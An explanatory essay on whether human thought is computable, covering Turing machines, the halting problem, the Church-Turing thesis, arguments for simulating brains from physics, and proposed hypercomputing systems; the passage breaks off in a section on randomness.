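# Whether human thought is computable, and whether intelligence appears suddenly or by degrees

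## What a Turing machine is and what the Church-Turing thesis says

A Turing machine is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following a finite table of rules. To ask whether human thought is computable is to ask whether such a machine could do everything a human mind does, a question that involves both logic and the philosophy of mind. If it could, a further question is whether intelligence is a rare exception among computable processes, either fully present or absent, or something that grows by degrees.

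The question of whether human thought is computable took its modern form from Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), although he wrote the paper to settle a problem about mathematics rather than minds. The German mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a general method of deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematical reasoning, is provable. Turing set out to show that no such method exists, which required an exact account of what a method is. He would not have needed that account just to present a particular method.

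Logicians call this kind of method an effective method. Jack Copeland's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives four conditions for one. It has finitely many exact instructions; it produces the result in finitely many steps if nobody makes a mistake; a person could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil; and it requires no insight or ingenuity from that person. Long division is an example. In the 1930s, businesses and governments employed thousands of people, called "computers", to do such calculations by rote.

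### The machine

Turing's machine is a stripped-down version of such a clerk. In place of paper it has a tape of squares, each of which is blank or bears one symbol from a finite list. At any moment the machine scans one square and is in one of a finite number of states. Those two facts alone settle what it does next: print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, change state. A table lists the rule for each case. Turing's first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end, and with its states renumbered the whole table is this:

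| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | move right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | move right | 1 |

The machine starts in state 1 on a blank tape. It prints 0, steps right and goes into state 2, which only steps right again, because Turing keeps every other square free for rough notes. State 3 prints 1 and steps right, and state 4 steps right again and returns the machine to state 1. This machine never reads what it has written, but Turing also gives a one-state version that does. On a blank square it prints 0, on a 0 it moves two squares right and prints 1, and on a 1 it moves two squares right and prints 0.

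Other machines take an input and halt. One such machine adds one to any whole number, written on the tape as a row of strokes. It starts at the left end of the row and follows two rules: if it reads a stroke, it moves right, and if it reads a blank, it prints a stroke and halts. A function is computable if there is a Turing machine that halts with the correct value for every argument.

Real numbers need their own definition of computability, because no machine can finish writing out the digits of a number like π. Turing called a real number computable if a machine can keep printing its digits forever. Mathematicians now call it computable if a machine can give, for any n, a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of the number. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) explains the change with the sum 0.222… + 0.777…. A machine that reads the two numbers digit by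 digit cannot safely print even the first digit of the answer, because a later pair of digits may produce a carry that turns 0.999… into 1.000…. Approximations avoid this problem. The same numbers are computable under both definitions, but the newer one suits physical quantities better, because it is sensible to ask for those to any chosen degree of accuracy.

Turing next turned tables into numbers. He spelled out each rule in an alphabet of seven characters and replaced each character with a digit. The first rule above (state 1, blank square, print 0, move right, state 2) becomes 3133253117, and all four rules in a row make a 47-digit number from which anyone can recover the machine. One machine's rule table can therefore be written on another machine's tape. Turing wrote out the rules for a universal machine, which starts with a description of another machine on its tape. At each step it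 finds the instruction that matches the other machine's state and scanned symbol, carries out that instruction on a written record of the other machine's tape, and writes down the new situation. Given the right description, it can compute anything that any Turing machine can. An ordinary programmable computer is universal in the same sense, except that its memory is finite.

Because Turing machines can be numbered, there are no more of them than there are whole numbers. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are vastly more real numbers than whole numbers, so most real numbers are uncomputable. This argument only compares quantities and does not give an example of something that machines cannot do.

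### A question that no machine can settle

The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. If the program stops, running it for long enough will show that it does, but if it never stops, running it for any length of time won't confirm that. The proof that no machine can always give the right answer goes as follows.

1. Suppose there is such a machine. Call it H. Given any program and any input, H stops and reports correctly whether that program halts on that input.
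2. Use H to build a new program, q. Given the description of a program p, q first runs H to find out whether p halts when p's own description is its input. If H reports that p halts, q goes into an endless loop. If H reports that p runs for ever, q halts at once.
3. Now run q on its own description.
4. If q halts, then H reported that it halts, and so q went into its endless loop. If q does not halt, then H reported that, and so q halted at once. Both cases are contradictory.
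5. Everything in q apart from H is ordinary programming. So H does not exist.

Logicians call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no single Turing machine correctly answers every yes-or-no question in the family. For any one program and input, a trivial machine gives the right answer, either one that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no". Many cases are also easy to decide in practice. Hamkins and Nenu observe, for example, that a program stuck in a repeating loop can eventually be detected. The difficult cases are programs that keep running without repeating, such as a search through larger and larger numbers for one that may not exist.

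Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu found neither the proof nor the phrase "halting problem" there, and Turing's machines are supposed to run forever. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis published the name in 1958. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it prints infinitely many digits. He then proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it ever prints a 0. The second result is essentially the halting problem, because any program can be modified to print a special symbol just before it stops. Hamkins and Nenu think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit.

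Turing used the printing result to answer Hilbert. For each machine, he constructed a logical formula that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints a 0. A machine that could test any formula for provability could therefore solve the printing problem. Since no machine can solve that problem, no machine can test every formula for provability.

### Turing's clerk

That shows only that no Turing machine can do the job, whereas Hilbert had asked for a method that a person could follow. The Church-Turing thesis connects the two. It is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by an effective method. The American logician Alonzo Church had reached the same answer to Hilbert a few months earlier, using a quite different formal definition of calculability, and Turing proved that the two definitions cover the same functions.

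Turing argues for the thesis mainly by breaking down the work of a clerk. He imagines the clerk using squared paper, as in a child's arithmetic book, then reduces the paper to a single strip because the second dimension is convenient but unnecessary. He then considers the clerk's limits.

The clerk uses finitely many symbols, because in an infinite set some would be too alike to tell apart. Combining symbols into strings does not remove this limit, because nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The clerk can therefore take in only up to some fixed number of squares at once, and has to look again to see more. Turing also assumes that only finitely many states of mind matter to the calculation, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too close to keep distinct. A clerk who seems to need more states can write more on the paper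 instead.

In one elementary step the clerk changes at most one symbol, and he shifts his attention only to squares within a fixed distance of those already in view. Turing considers the objection that a clerk might jump to a distant square because it has a special mark. If the mark is a single symbol, there are only finitely many such squares, and the argument still holds. If the mark is a long string of symbols, the clerk does not recognise it at a glance. A reader looking for Theorem 157767733443477 in a long paper must compare the figures one by one, perhaps ticking them off in pencil, and a machine can do that too. The symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind together determine his next step.

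For readers uneasy about "states of mind", Turing substitutes written notes. A clerk can always stop work, leave himself a note on how to go on, and come back later. If he does this after every step, the notes and the tape together hold everything the calculation needs.

Shagrir's *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines* sets out the argument as two premises. The first is that a human computer is subject to these limits, and the second is that a Turing machine can compute any function that a computer under these limits can compute. The second premise is a theorem, easily proved by giving the machine a state for each of the human computer's states of mind and having it imitate each elementary step in one or more steps of its own. The first premise rests on facts about human eyesight and memory rather than on a proof, and Turing held that all arguments for the thesis are fundamentally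 "appeals to intuition".

Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, point out that every attempt to find a counterexample to the thesis has failed, and that four very different definitions from 1936, by Turing, Church, Kleene and Emil Post, cover the same functions. Another argument treats calculation as a kind of logical deduction, which a universal machine can reproduce. The logician Saul Kripke entertained the idea that this argument amounts to a proof. Copeland and Shagrir disagree, because one still has to accept without proof that first-order logic can express every step of every calculation. This disagreement is mostly about whether the thesis has been proved, rather than whether it is true. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, still treat it as a rare success in replacing a vague notion with an exact one.

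The same features that make the argument strong also keep it narrow. Turing needs only finitely many states of mind because he counts only those that affect the next entry in the sum. He can assume that the symbols in view and the state of mind determine the next step because the clerk is following instructions. His argument gives no reason to think that the same person, looking for a proof or recognising a face without instructions, has finitely many sharply distinct relevant states or works only by small local changes. Both may still be true, but he based his premises on the clerk's work. Even some artificial systems don't fit those premises. In John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a simple rule, every cell updates at the same moment, however large the grid. A Turing machine can still work out what the grid will do, but showing this requires a different argument. In a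 1945 design for an early electronic computer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing described the machine's problems as a subset of those that clerks could solve by fixed rules and "without understanding".

### The Church-Turing fallacy

Many writers have inferred from the Church-Turing thesis that mental processes are computable, which Copeland calls the Church-Turing fallacy. His encyclopedia entry gives examples. The philosopher John Searle wrote in 1992 that Church's thesis trivially implies that a digital computer could simulate the operations of the brain. Paul and Patricia Churchland took Turing's results to entail that a computer with enough memory and time can produce any rule-governed pattern of responses. The halting problem refutes the Churchlands' claim, because answering "yes" for programs that halt and "no" for the rest is a definite pattern that no Turing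 machine can produce.

A valid argument would need a second premise, that an effective method could yield whatever a mind does. The controversy is about that premise, which is easy to leave out. Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher who has written against this inference, wrote the article on artificial intelligence for a 2006 encyclopedia of the philosophy of science. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, he reports that when his copy arrived, the article said that if Turing's thesis is correct, stored-program computers can perform any computation and can reproduce mental processes. He admits that this is a perfect example of the fallacy. The version he submitted had a second condition, which was lost before publication. It said that if Turing's thesis is correct, computers can perform any computation until they run out of memory, and that if Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's theory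 that mental processes are computations is also correct, computers can reproduce mental processes.

Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, objects that Copeland's reading of the thesis is too narrow, because Church and Turing had machines in mind as well as clerks. Calculating machines had existed for centuries, Turing's paper defines a computable number as one whose decimal a machine can write down, and in a 1947 lecture he called "rule of thumb" processes and "machine processes" synonymous. Copeland replies that Turing explained in the same lecture that by a machine process he meant one that his own type of machine could carry out, so the remark restates the original thesis. Shagrir's history helps explain how the two readings arose. He agrees with Copeland about what the thesis meant in 1936, but finds that later computer science textbooks state it for machines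 in general.

Müller also accuses Copeland of attacking a straw man. Copeland contrasts the Church-Turing thesis with a much stronger "maximality thesis", the claim that no machine working from a finite program can compute anything that effective methods cannot, and then describes imaginary machines that would violate it. Müller argues that the traditional thesis was always about algorithms, which are digital and proceed step by step, so an analogue device that does not work in steps is not a counterexample to it.

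Even if Müller is right, a thesis about step-by-step digital procedures applies to a brain only if the brain works by such procedures. Müller sees good reason to believe that analogue mechanisms could compute functions that no Turing machine can. The inference from the thesis to minds therefore needs an extra premise on his reading, as it does on Copeland's. Physical versions of the thesis, which concern what any finite physical system can do, would cover brains directly, but they are separate claims and need evidence from physics.

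### Four things that "thought can be computed" might mean

Piccinini's phrase "reproduce mental processes" is also ambiguous. People who argue over whether thought can be computed often have different claims in mind, and an argument that settles one may not settle the others.

The most modest claim, called mechanism, is that some Turing machine could talk, plan, joke and prove theorems as people do, without being a copy of any particular person. Predicting what a particular person will say at noon tomorrow is harder, because the machine needs her exact current state as well as the right rules. Similarly, a weather model can produce realistic weather and still be wrong about next month.

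Computationalism is the claim that thinking consists of computation. If it is true, and the computation is of Turing's kind, then mechanism is also true. But mechanism does not imply computationalism, just as a computer can work out the path of a planet without many people concluding that the planet is computing. The last claim is that running the right program is enough to have a mind, with whatever understanding and experience that involves. One can accept computationalism about human thinking and still deny this, for instance by holding that experience depends on living tissue.

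| Claim | Arguments that bear on it |
|---|---|
| A machine could behave like a person in general (mechanism) | Whether computers can simulate physics, and so brains; proposed uncomputable processes in physics or in neurons; Gödel's theorem; common sense and relevance |
| A machine could predict one particular person | Chaos, chance events, and the limits of measuring a brain |
| Thinking is computation (computationalism) | Whether brains compute or merely have a computable description |
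| Running the right program is enough to have a mind | The Chinese room and arguments from conscious experience |

Chaos, for example, may make it impossible to predict a person, but that is no reason to doubt that a machine could behave like one. In his Chinese room thought experiment, Searle grants that the machine behaves like a human and disputes only the last claim. An argument from Gödel's theorem that mathematicians can do more than any machine would, if sound, refute far more, because it would rule out mechanism and therefore Turing-style computationalism too.

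"Computable" here means computable with unlimited time and tape, so something computable may still be impossible to compute in practice. Ladha and colleagues recall an example from the logician Paul Bernays: 67 raised to the power 257⁷²⁹ is computable by schoolroom multiplication, but nobody will ever write it out. A mind could likewise be computable and still be beyond any machine that anyone could build. The arguments from common sense mostly concern this practical limit.

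## The argument from physics that a brain can be simulated

Turing's analysis of the clerk does not cover brains, so people who think that a machine could match a human mind usually argue from physics instead. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy.
3. Therefore a universal Turing machine can simulate a brain to any chosen accuracy.

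A simulated brain would produce the nerve signals that a real one sends to the muscles, and those signals determine what a person says, writes and does. If the simulation also received signals like those from the eyes and ears, it would respond to them as a person does. The conclusion that a brain can be simulated therefore supports mechanism.

Few people dispute the first premise. A brain has a limited size, mass and supply of energy. Blood, hormones and the senses all affect it, but a system that also includes the body and the room around it is still finite. The people most likely to object think that a mind involves something besides a brain. *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, 2018) quotes the logician Kurt Gödel's opinion that the brain is "a computing machine connected with a spirit". On Gödel's view, a perfect simulation of the brain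 would leave out whatever the spirit contributes.

The second premise is much less certain, and Turing did not take it for granted. Copeland and colleagues point out that, in a 1951 BBC radio lecture, he suggested a computer might be unable to simulate the brain because the brain is quantum-mechanical.

### Three theses about physical systems

Two physicists published versions of the second premise in 1985. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, expected universal computers to be able to simulate any physical system, provided that every such system holds only a finite density of information and transmits it at a finite rate through a space with finitely many dimensions. He argued that for many systems no calculation reaches the outcome faster than going through every step, so a computer might be able to simulate a brain without being able to work out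 what the brain will do before it does it.

Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed the stricter principle that a universal machine working "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every physical system that could exist with finite resources. A machine works by finite means if only a finite part of it moves in any one step, the motion depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the motion can be written down in full. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the machine from the system, even statistically.

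Turing machines fail Deutsch's test in classical physics. A pendulum can start from any of a continuous range of positions, and there are more of those than there are finite inputs to write on a tape. Deutsch responded by replacing the Turing machine with a quantum computer. The philosophers Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, keep the Turing machine and ask only for approximation. They build on a distinction of Piccinini's and separate three claims:

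| Thesis | Claim |
|---|---|
| Modest | A Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing system computes |
| Bold | A universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy |
| Super-bold | A Turing machine can work out every physical aspect of any physical system's behaviour, including the answers to yes-or-no questions about its entire future |

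The super-bold thesis entails the bold thesis, which entails the modest one. A counterexample to the modest thesis would therefore refute all three, while a counterexample to the super-bold thesis might refute only that one.

The argument about brains uses the bold thesis. The modest thesis would be enough only with the added premise that brains compute, which is disputed. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky was willing to describe orbiting planets as computing, and if every physical process is a computation, the two theses are equivalent. Piccinini holds that planets do not compute, and on his view a theory of computing systems might not apply to brains.

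The argument also doesn't need the super-bold thesis. Pitowsky gives the stability of the solar system as one example of a question about an unlimited future. A machine might be able to calculate where every planet will be on any given date, but not whether the solar system is stable. Similarly, a universal Turing machine can imitate any program step by step, but no machine can tell for every program whether it will halt. There might likewise be no general way to determine whether an immortal person would ever change her mind about something, even if a machine could work out what she would think on any particular day.

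### Gandy's four principles

Robin Gandy, Turing's only PhD student, tried in 1980 to do for machines what Turing had done for clerks. He made two physical assumptions: the parts of a machine cannot be smaller than some minimum size, and no influence travels faster than light. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computation*, put the four principles that he used into plain terms:

1. **Form of description.** A set of possible states, together with a fixed rule that leads from each state to the next, describes the machine.
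2. **Limitation of hierarchy.** A state may consist of parts that have parts of their own, but there is a fixed limit on how complex this structure can get.
3. **Unique reassembly.** Every state is an assembly of basic parts of limited size, and there are only so many types of basic part.
4. **Local causation.** What happens to each part depends only on a limited neighbourhood around it.

The fourth principle comes from the two physical assumptions. An influence can travel only a limited distance in a fixed time, and only a limited number of parts of a minimum size fit within that distance.

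Conway's Game of Life fits all four principles. Its grid can be any size, but a list of which cells are on and which are off describes it completely, and each cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can compute anything that a machine fitting these principles can, even if any number of its parts change at once. His theorem covers the parallel processes that Turing's analysis of the clerk left out.

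Brains fit some of this description. Neurons have a minimum size, and their signals travel far slower than light. But Gandy excluded analogue devices, and the voltage across a neuron's membrane varies continuously. His first principle excludes chance, which may affect whether a signal crosses from one neuron to the next, and treats change as a sequence of steps, whereas neurons have no common clock. Copeland and Shagrir show that, without a common clock, two simple machines printing on the same tape could in principle produce an uncomputable sequence if the delays between their steps were uncomputable.

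Copeland and colleagues also find that the first principle tacitly assumes that each stage of a process depends on the stage just before it. A machine that completed infinitely many steps in a finite time would break this assumption, because its final stage would have no stage just before it. Nobody has evidence that neurons do this or that the delays between their signals are uncomputable. But Gandy's theorem supports the second premise only for an idealised brain made of discrete parts, so the continuous quantities in a real brain need separate treatment.

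### Quantities that vary continuously

Piccinini objected to the bold thesis because most real numbers are uncomputable. If physical quantities can take any real value, most physical processes turn one uncomputable number into another, and he took every such operation to be uncomputable. Copeland and Shagrir agree that nobody can write an uncomputable number in full on a Turing machine's tape. They reply that the bold thesis requires only approximation, and use definitions by the logician Andrzej Grzegorczyk to make this precise.

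A machine can list fractions that converge *effectively* on any computable number, which means that a computable function gives how far down the list to go for any chosen accuracy.

Convergence alone does not make a limit computable. Suppose that a machine runs every program at once, a few steps at a time, and adds 1/2ⁱ to a running total whenever program number i halts. The total climbs towards a definite limit. If a machine could determine when the total was less than 1/2ⁱ below that limit, it could also determine whether program i ever halts, because a program still running at that point would push the total past the limit if it halted. No machine can do this for every program, so the limit is uncomputable even though a machine can list fractions that approach it.

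A function f on a bounded interval is computable if it meets two conditions. First, it must turn every computable sequence of numbers into another computable sequence. Second, it must be effectively continuous, meaning that there is a computable function g such that, for every whole number k, if two inputs differ by less than 1/g(k), the outputs differ by less than 1/2ᵏ. The machine can then use g to calculate how precise the input must be to give the output to a required precision.

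Addition passes easily, because finding x + y to within a thousandth only requires knowing x and y each to within a two-thousandth. This is true even when x, y and their sum are all uncomputable numbers, so addition is a computable function even then. One function that fails equals 0 when x is zero or less and 1 when x is greater than zero. If x begins 0.000000, no number of further zeros will show which value is right.

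Copeland and Shagrir find that the known laws of physics mostly yield functions that are computable in this sense. An exception involving the wave equation depends on starting conditions that may never arise in nature. Heat in the brain is a further reason to think that approximation is enough. It constantly disturbs the voltages in neurons, which scrambles their later digits. If thinking required those digits to be exactly right, people could not think.

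### Quantum mechanics

Turing's doubt in 1951 was about quantum mechanics, but a classical machine can simulate quantum systems too. Three particles that each have two basic states, up and down, have eight possible arrangements. Their quantum state assigns each arrangement a complex number called an amplitude, whose squared size is the probability of finding that arrangement in a measurement. To simulate the particles, a machine stores the eight amplitudes, updates them by repeated multiplication and addition, and calculates the probabilities. A Turing machine can do this arithmetic to any chosen accuracy.

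Simulation is difficult because each extra particle doubles the number of amplitudes. Fifty particles have about 10¹⁵ of them, and 300 particles have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some methods save memory by calculating contributions one at a time, but they take exponentially long. No known classical method is fast for quantum systems in general, though nobody has proved that such a method is impossible. Since the argument from physics allows unlimited time and tape, this difficulty does not refute it.

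A quantum computer could avoid much of this computation, but it would not compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. Deutsch found that his universal quantum computer can compute exactly the same functions from whole numbers to whole numbers as a Turing machine.

The general rules of quantum theory alone do not guarantee computability. They require only that a system's evolution be "unitary", which roughly means that it is reversible and keeps the probabilities adding up to one. One can define a unitary operation that takes the number of any program and flips a bit if that program halts, but no known force carries out such an operation. The case for computability therefore also depends on which forces exist.

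Randomness is a further complication, because no machine can compute an infinite random sequence, as Alonzo Church showed in 1940. Copeland and Shagrir therefore regard the bold thesis as false if nature can produce random digits without end. But mechanism requires only a simulation that meets Deutsch's standard, which for a random system means matching its probabilities. A Turing machine with a source of random digits can do that to any chosen accuracy.

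### How many states a brain can have

Another argument avoids real numbers by limiting how much information a brain can contain. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived an upper limit on the information in any region of finite size and energy. In bits, the limit is

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the region, E is the total energy including the energy equivalent of its mass, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a brain with a mass of 1.5 kilograms and a radius of 6.7 centimetres, E is about 1.35 × 10¹⁷ joules and the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. The number of distinguishable states is then at most 2 raised to that power, a number with about 7.8 × 10⁴¹ digits. This is a very generous limit. The ordinary thermodynamic entropy of 1.5 kilograms of water at body temperature corresponds to only about 6 × 10²⁶ bits.

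If the brain has a finite number of possible states, a finite table could give its state a microsecond later for every combination of present state and sensory input, or the probability of each possible next state if chance plays a part. A Turing machine can have any finite table built into its rules. So as long as the laws of nature stay the same, nothing inside the brain could make its behaviour uncomputable, even if the entries in the table followed no pattern.

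A finite number of states also makes questions about the unlimited future easier to answer. Wolfram observes that the fate of a pattern on a finite grid is always decidable, because the grid has a finite number of possible patterns and must eventually repeat one. The same would be true of a finite, isolated system that followed fixed laws without chance. Conversely, Copeland and Shagrir point out that the super-bold thesis can be true only if the universe cannot supply unlimited memory. Otherwise somebody could in principle build a universal Turing machine, and the halting problem would be an undecidable question about a physical object.

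The finite-state argument depends on the limit, and the support for the limit is theoretical rather than experimental. Bekenstein derived it from a thought experiment about lowering objects into black holes, and Horacio Casini proved a version within quantum field theory in 2008. The limit also applies only to states that a measurement could tell apart with certainty. A quantum system can be in a combination of those states with continuously varying amplitudes, so a simulation still has to approximate the amplitudes. But there are only finitely many of them, which removes the main difficulty.

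### A lookup table for a lifetime

A cruder argument ignores what happens inside the brain. If a person's senses deliver at most a billion bits per second, they deliver at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ bits over 80 years, or about 2.5 billion seconds. The number of possible sensory histories then has about 7.6 × 10¹⁷ digits. A finite table could therefore list every possible history up to each moment of the person's life, along with what she would do next. Some Turing machine contains this table and would behave exactly as she would for as long as she lives.

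This makes mechanism about one lifetime's behaviour true for almost any kind of brain. Even if her neurons contained a device that solved the halting problem, she could answer only finitely many halting questions before she died, and the table could list the answers. A single number could replace that part of the table. For any finite set of programs, there is a whole number B such that every program in the set that halts does so within B steps. Given B, a machine could run each program for B steps, and any program still running would never halt. There is no general method for finding B. In an unpublished 1993 manuscript, which Copeland and Shagrir quote, Gandy used this fact to argue that nobody could design an analogue machine to answer such questions without already knowing a suitable B.

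The same reasoning shows that any thousand coin tosses are computable, since a machine could have the results written into its rules. We learn no more about thought from the lookup table than we learn about coins from that machine, which is nothing. To fill in the table, someone would already have to know what the person would do in every possible situation, and the table gives no reason to think that her responses follow any rule shorter than a list of them.

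People who disagree about mechanism want to know whether a program much shorter than the table would do, and whether it would keep working if the person had unlimited time and paper. If the bold thesis is true, the laws of physics and a description of the brain at one moment amount to such a program, whether or not anyone could ever obtain that description. Even a description of 10⁴² bits is tiny compared with a table whose number of rows has more than 10¹⁷ digits.

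### The evidence for the bold thesis

Copeland and Shagrir conclude that all three theses are open empirical hypotheses, though the truth of the modest one also depends on what counts as physical computation. Deutsch likewise treats his principle as a claim about nature. He argues that people can build calculators because the laws of physics happen to allow machines that add and multiply, and that logic alone does not rule out a device that computes something no Turing machine can. He compares his principle to the third law of thermodynamics, which states that no finite process can cool anything to absolute zero. Physicists could not refute that law directly by measuring a temperature, because no thermometer can distinguish absolute zero from a slightly higher temperature. But they would give it up if a theory that contradicted it survived thorough testing.

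The best evidence for the bold thesis is indirect. Well-tested theories mostly give computable results. Quantum computers are faster at some problems, but ordinary computers could solve the same problems given enough time. Logicians and physicists have looked for uncomputable processes in physics since the 1960s, and Copeland and colleagues know of no empirical evidence that any exist. All this falls well short of proof, particularly since physicists have no accepted theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity.

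The argument about brains, however, needs the bold thesis to hold only for warm, slow-moving matter in weak gravity, where physicists have tested the known laws very thoroughly. A machine that used a black hole to solve the halting problem would refute the bold thesis but not this narrower premise. An uncomputable process would block the argument only if it occurred inside living brains and affected what people say and do.

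## Physical processes proposed as uncomputable

Mathematicians and physicists have described several systems that seem to exceed what Turing machines can compute. For each one, it matters whether its behaviour at a given moment is uncomputable, or only the answer to some question about its unlimited future. It also matters whether the system needs infinite precision, memory or time, and whether a brain could use it.

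### Waves

The wave equation, which describes how sound spreads through air, provides the best-known exception to the rule that physical laws give computable results. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved in 1981 that a wave can start out computable and become uncomputable. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* (2022) states a version in which a wave in three-dimensional space has computable values everywhere at the start but an uncomputable value at the centre at time 2π.

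A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the air starts still, with a pressure f(r) that depends only on the distance r from some centre. If sound travels one unit of distance per unit of time, the pressure at the centre at time t is f(t) + t × f′(t), where f′ is the slope of f. This pressure depends on the slope of the starting pressure as well as its value, and a computable function can have an uncomputable slope.

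One such starting wave has a ripple at distance 2π for every program that halts. If program i halts after s steps, its ripple has a height of 1/2ⁱ⁺ˢ and a slope of 1/2ⁱ at that distance. A machine can compute the starting wave to any chosen accuracy by running a limited number of programs for a limited number of steps, because the other ripples are too low to matter. But the slope at 2π is the sum of 1/2ⁱ over every program that halts, and no machine can compute that sum.

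*Algorithmic Information Theoretic Issues in Quantum Mechanics* gives the general rule behind the result. A linear operation of this kind turns every computable input into a computable output only if it is bounded, meaning its output is never larger than some fixed multiple of its input. If size is measured by the wave's greatest height, the wave equation is unbounded, because very low but steep ripples can produce a high pressure at the centre.

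The difficulty disappears if one measures waves by their energy, which depends on their slopes. A wave keeps its total energy as it spreads, so a small error in the energy of the starting wave remains small. *Computability of the Solutions to Navier-Stokes Equations via Recursive Approximation* (2019) reports that this approach resolved the controversy, because a machine can then compute the later wave from the starting one. The approach treats a wave as a set of local averages rather than values at single points. This suits physics, since a microphone also averages pressure over a small area.

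Copeland and Shagrir quote two simpler objections from Pitowsky, that such a complicated starting wave would hardly arise naturally and that physicists never measure anything to more than a few decimal places. In the simplified example, with a metre as the unit of distance, a program that halts after 40 steps needs ripples about six trillionths of a metre long. That is far smaller than an atom, so neither air nor brain tissue could carry them. Pitowsky still thought the theorem was important because it showed that physical processes do not necessarily preserve computability.

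### Accelerating machines

Computing a function that no Turing machine can compute is called hypercomputation, and many schemes for it involve completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. Potgieter (2011), in *Zeno machines and hypercomputation*, examines the simplest one, a Turing machine that takes half an hour for its first step, a quarter of an hour for its second, an eighth for its third and so on, so that it completes infinitely many steps in an hour. To determine whether a program halts, the machine writes 0 on its output tape and runs the program for one step, two steps, three steps and so on. If the program ever halts, the machine changes the 0 to a 1. After an hour, the tape shows whether the program halts.

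Potgieter finds that the machine's state after an hour is not always well defined. Suppose it searches the whole numbers in batches for twin primes, primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. It writes 0 at the start of each batch and changes the 0 to 1 if it finds a pair. If there are infinitely many pairs, the symbol changes infinitely often, and the rules don't determine what the tape shows at the end of the hour. He also proves that no accelerating machine can solve the halting problem for accelerating machines, using much the same argument as for Turing machines.

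Nobody knows how to build a machine whose steps keep getting shorter. Before the 160th step, the time available for each step would fall below the Planck time of about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, and shorter times may have no physical meaning. Neurons would fail much sooner, because a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire and the 22nd step would have to be quicker than that.

### A computer near a black hole

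General relativity suggests a way to avoid speeding up the machine, because clocks run at different rates in different gravitational fields. Wüthrich (2014), in *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer*, stresses that the computer in this scheme runs at its normal speed for ever. The person waiting for the answer experiences only a finite time. Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, describe how this could work near a large, slowly rotating black hole:

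1. The programmer and the computer start together outside the black hole. She gives the computer a program and an input, and wants to know whether the program halts.
2. The computer goes into a circular orbit and runs the program, for ever if necessary. It sends her a signal only if the program halts.
3. The programmer falls into the black hole. Because it rotates, it has a second horizon inside the first, and its singularity is a ring that she can avoid.
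4. She reaches the inner horizon after a finite time on her own clock. Any signal that the computer ever sends, however late, reaches her by then.
5. If she has received a signal, the program halts. If she has not, it never halts.

A black hole without rotation or electric charge would not work, because an observer falling in would hit the singularity before the later signals could reach her.

The philosophers John Earman and John Norton pointed out in 1993 that the signal might destroy her. As she nears the inner horizon, light from the outside world's whole future reaches her in a shorter and shorter time, so it shifts towards the blue and gains energy without limit. Etesi and Németi reply that the computer sends at most one short message, which would deliver finite energy. They also cite a calculation for a black hole of ten million solar masses, in which tidal forces at the inner horizon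 stretch a body by no more than one part in 10⁵⁵. But Wüthrich observes that light from all the other sources outside would reach her too, and would kill her unless those sources faded quickly enough.

She also needs to know when she has passed the inner horizon, because a late signal could still arrive until then. Wüthrich explains that nothing in her surroundings marks the horizon. Its position depends on the overall structure of spacetime, which she could never fully determine by observing from inside.

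The computer would have problems as well. Copeland and Shagrir discuss the objection that an endless computation may need unlimited memory, and therefore unlimited matter and energy. Etesi and Németi admit that quantum effects, which they leave out of their model, could ruin it. The programmer would have to detect shorter and shorter signals, perhaps shorter than the Planck time. Black holes also slowly evaporate. One of ten million solar masses would last roughly 10⁸⁸ years, but the scheme requires the computer to keep signalling into it for ever.

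Wüthrich quotes Piccinini, who accepts that such machines are possible in principle but denies that they refute the physical thesis now or in the foreseeable future. A brain certainly could not work this way, because the scheme needs an unlimited difference between clocks, and Earth's gravity makes clocks at the top and bottom of a person's head differ by only about 50 nanoseconds over 80 years.

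### Randomness

Randomness is a more realistic candidate, because random processes may well occur in brains. Potgieter cites a result by Willem Fouché about Brownian motion, the mathematical model of how a small particle jitters in a fluid. With probability one, no Turing machine can approximate the particle's position at a given moment to arbitrary accuracy.

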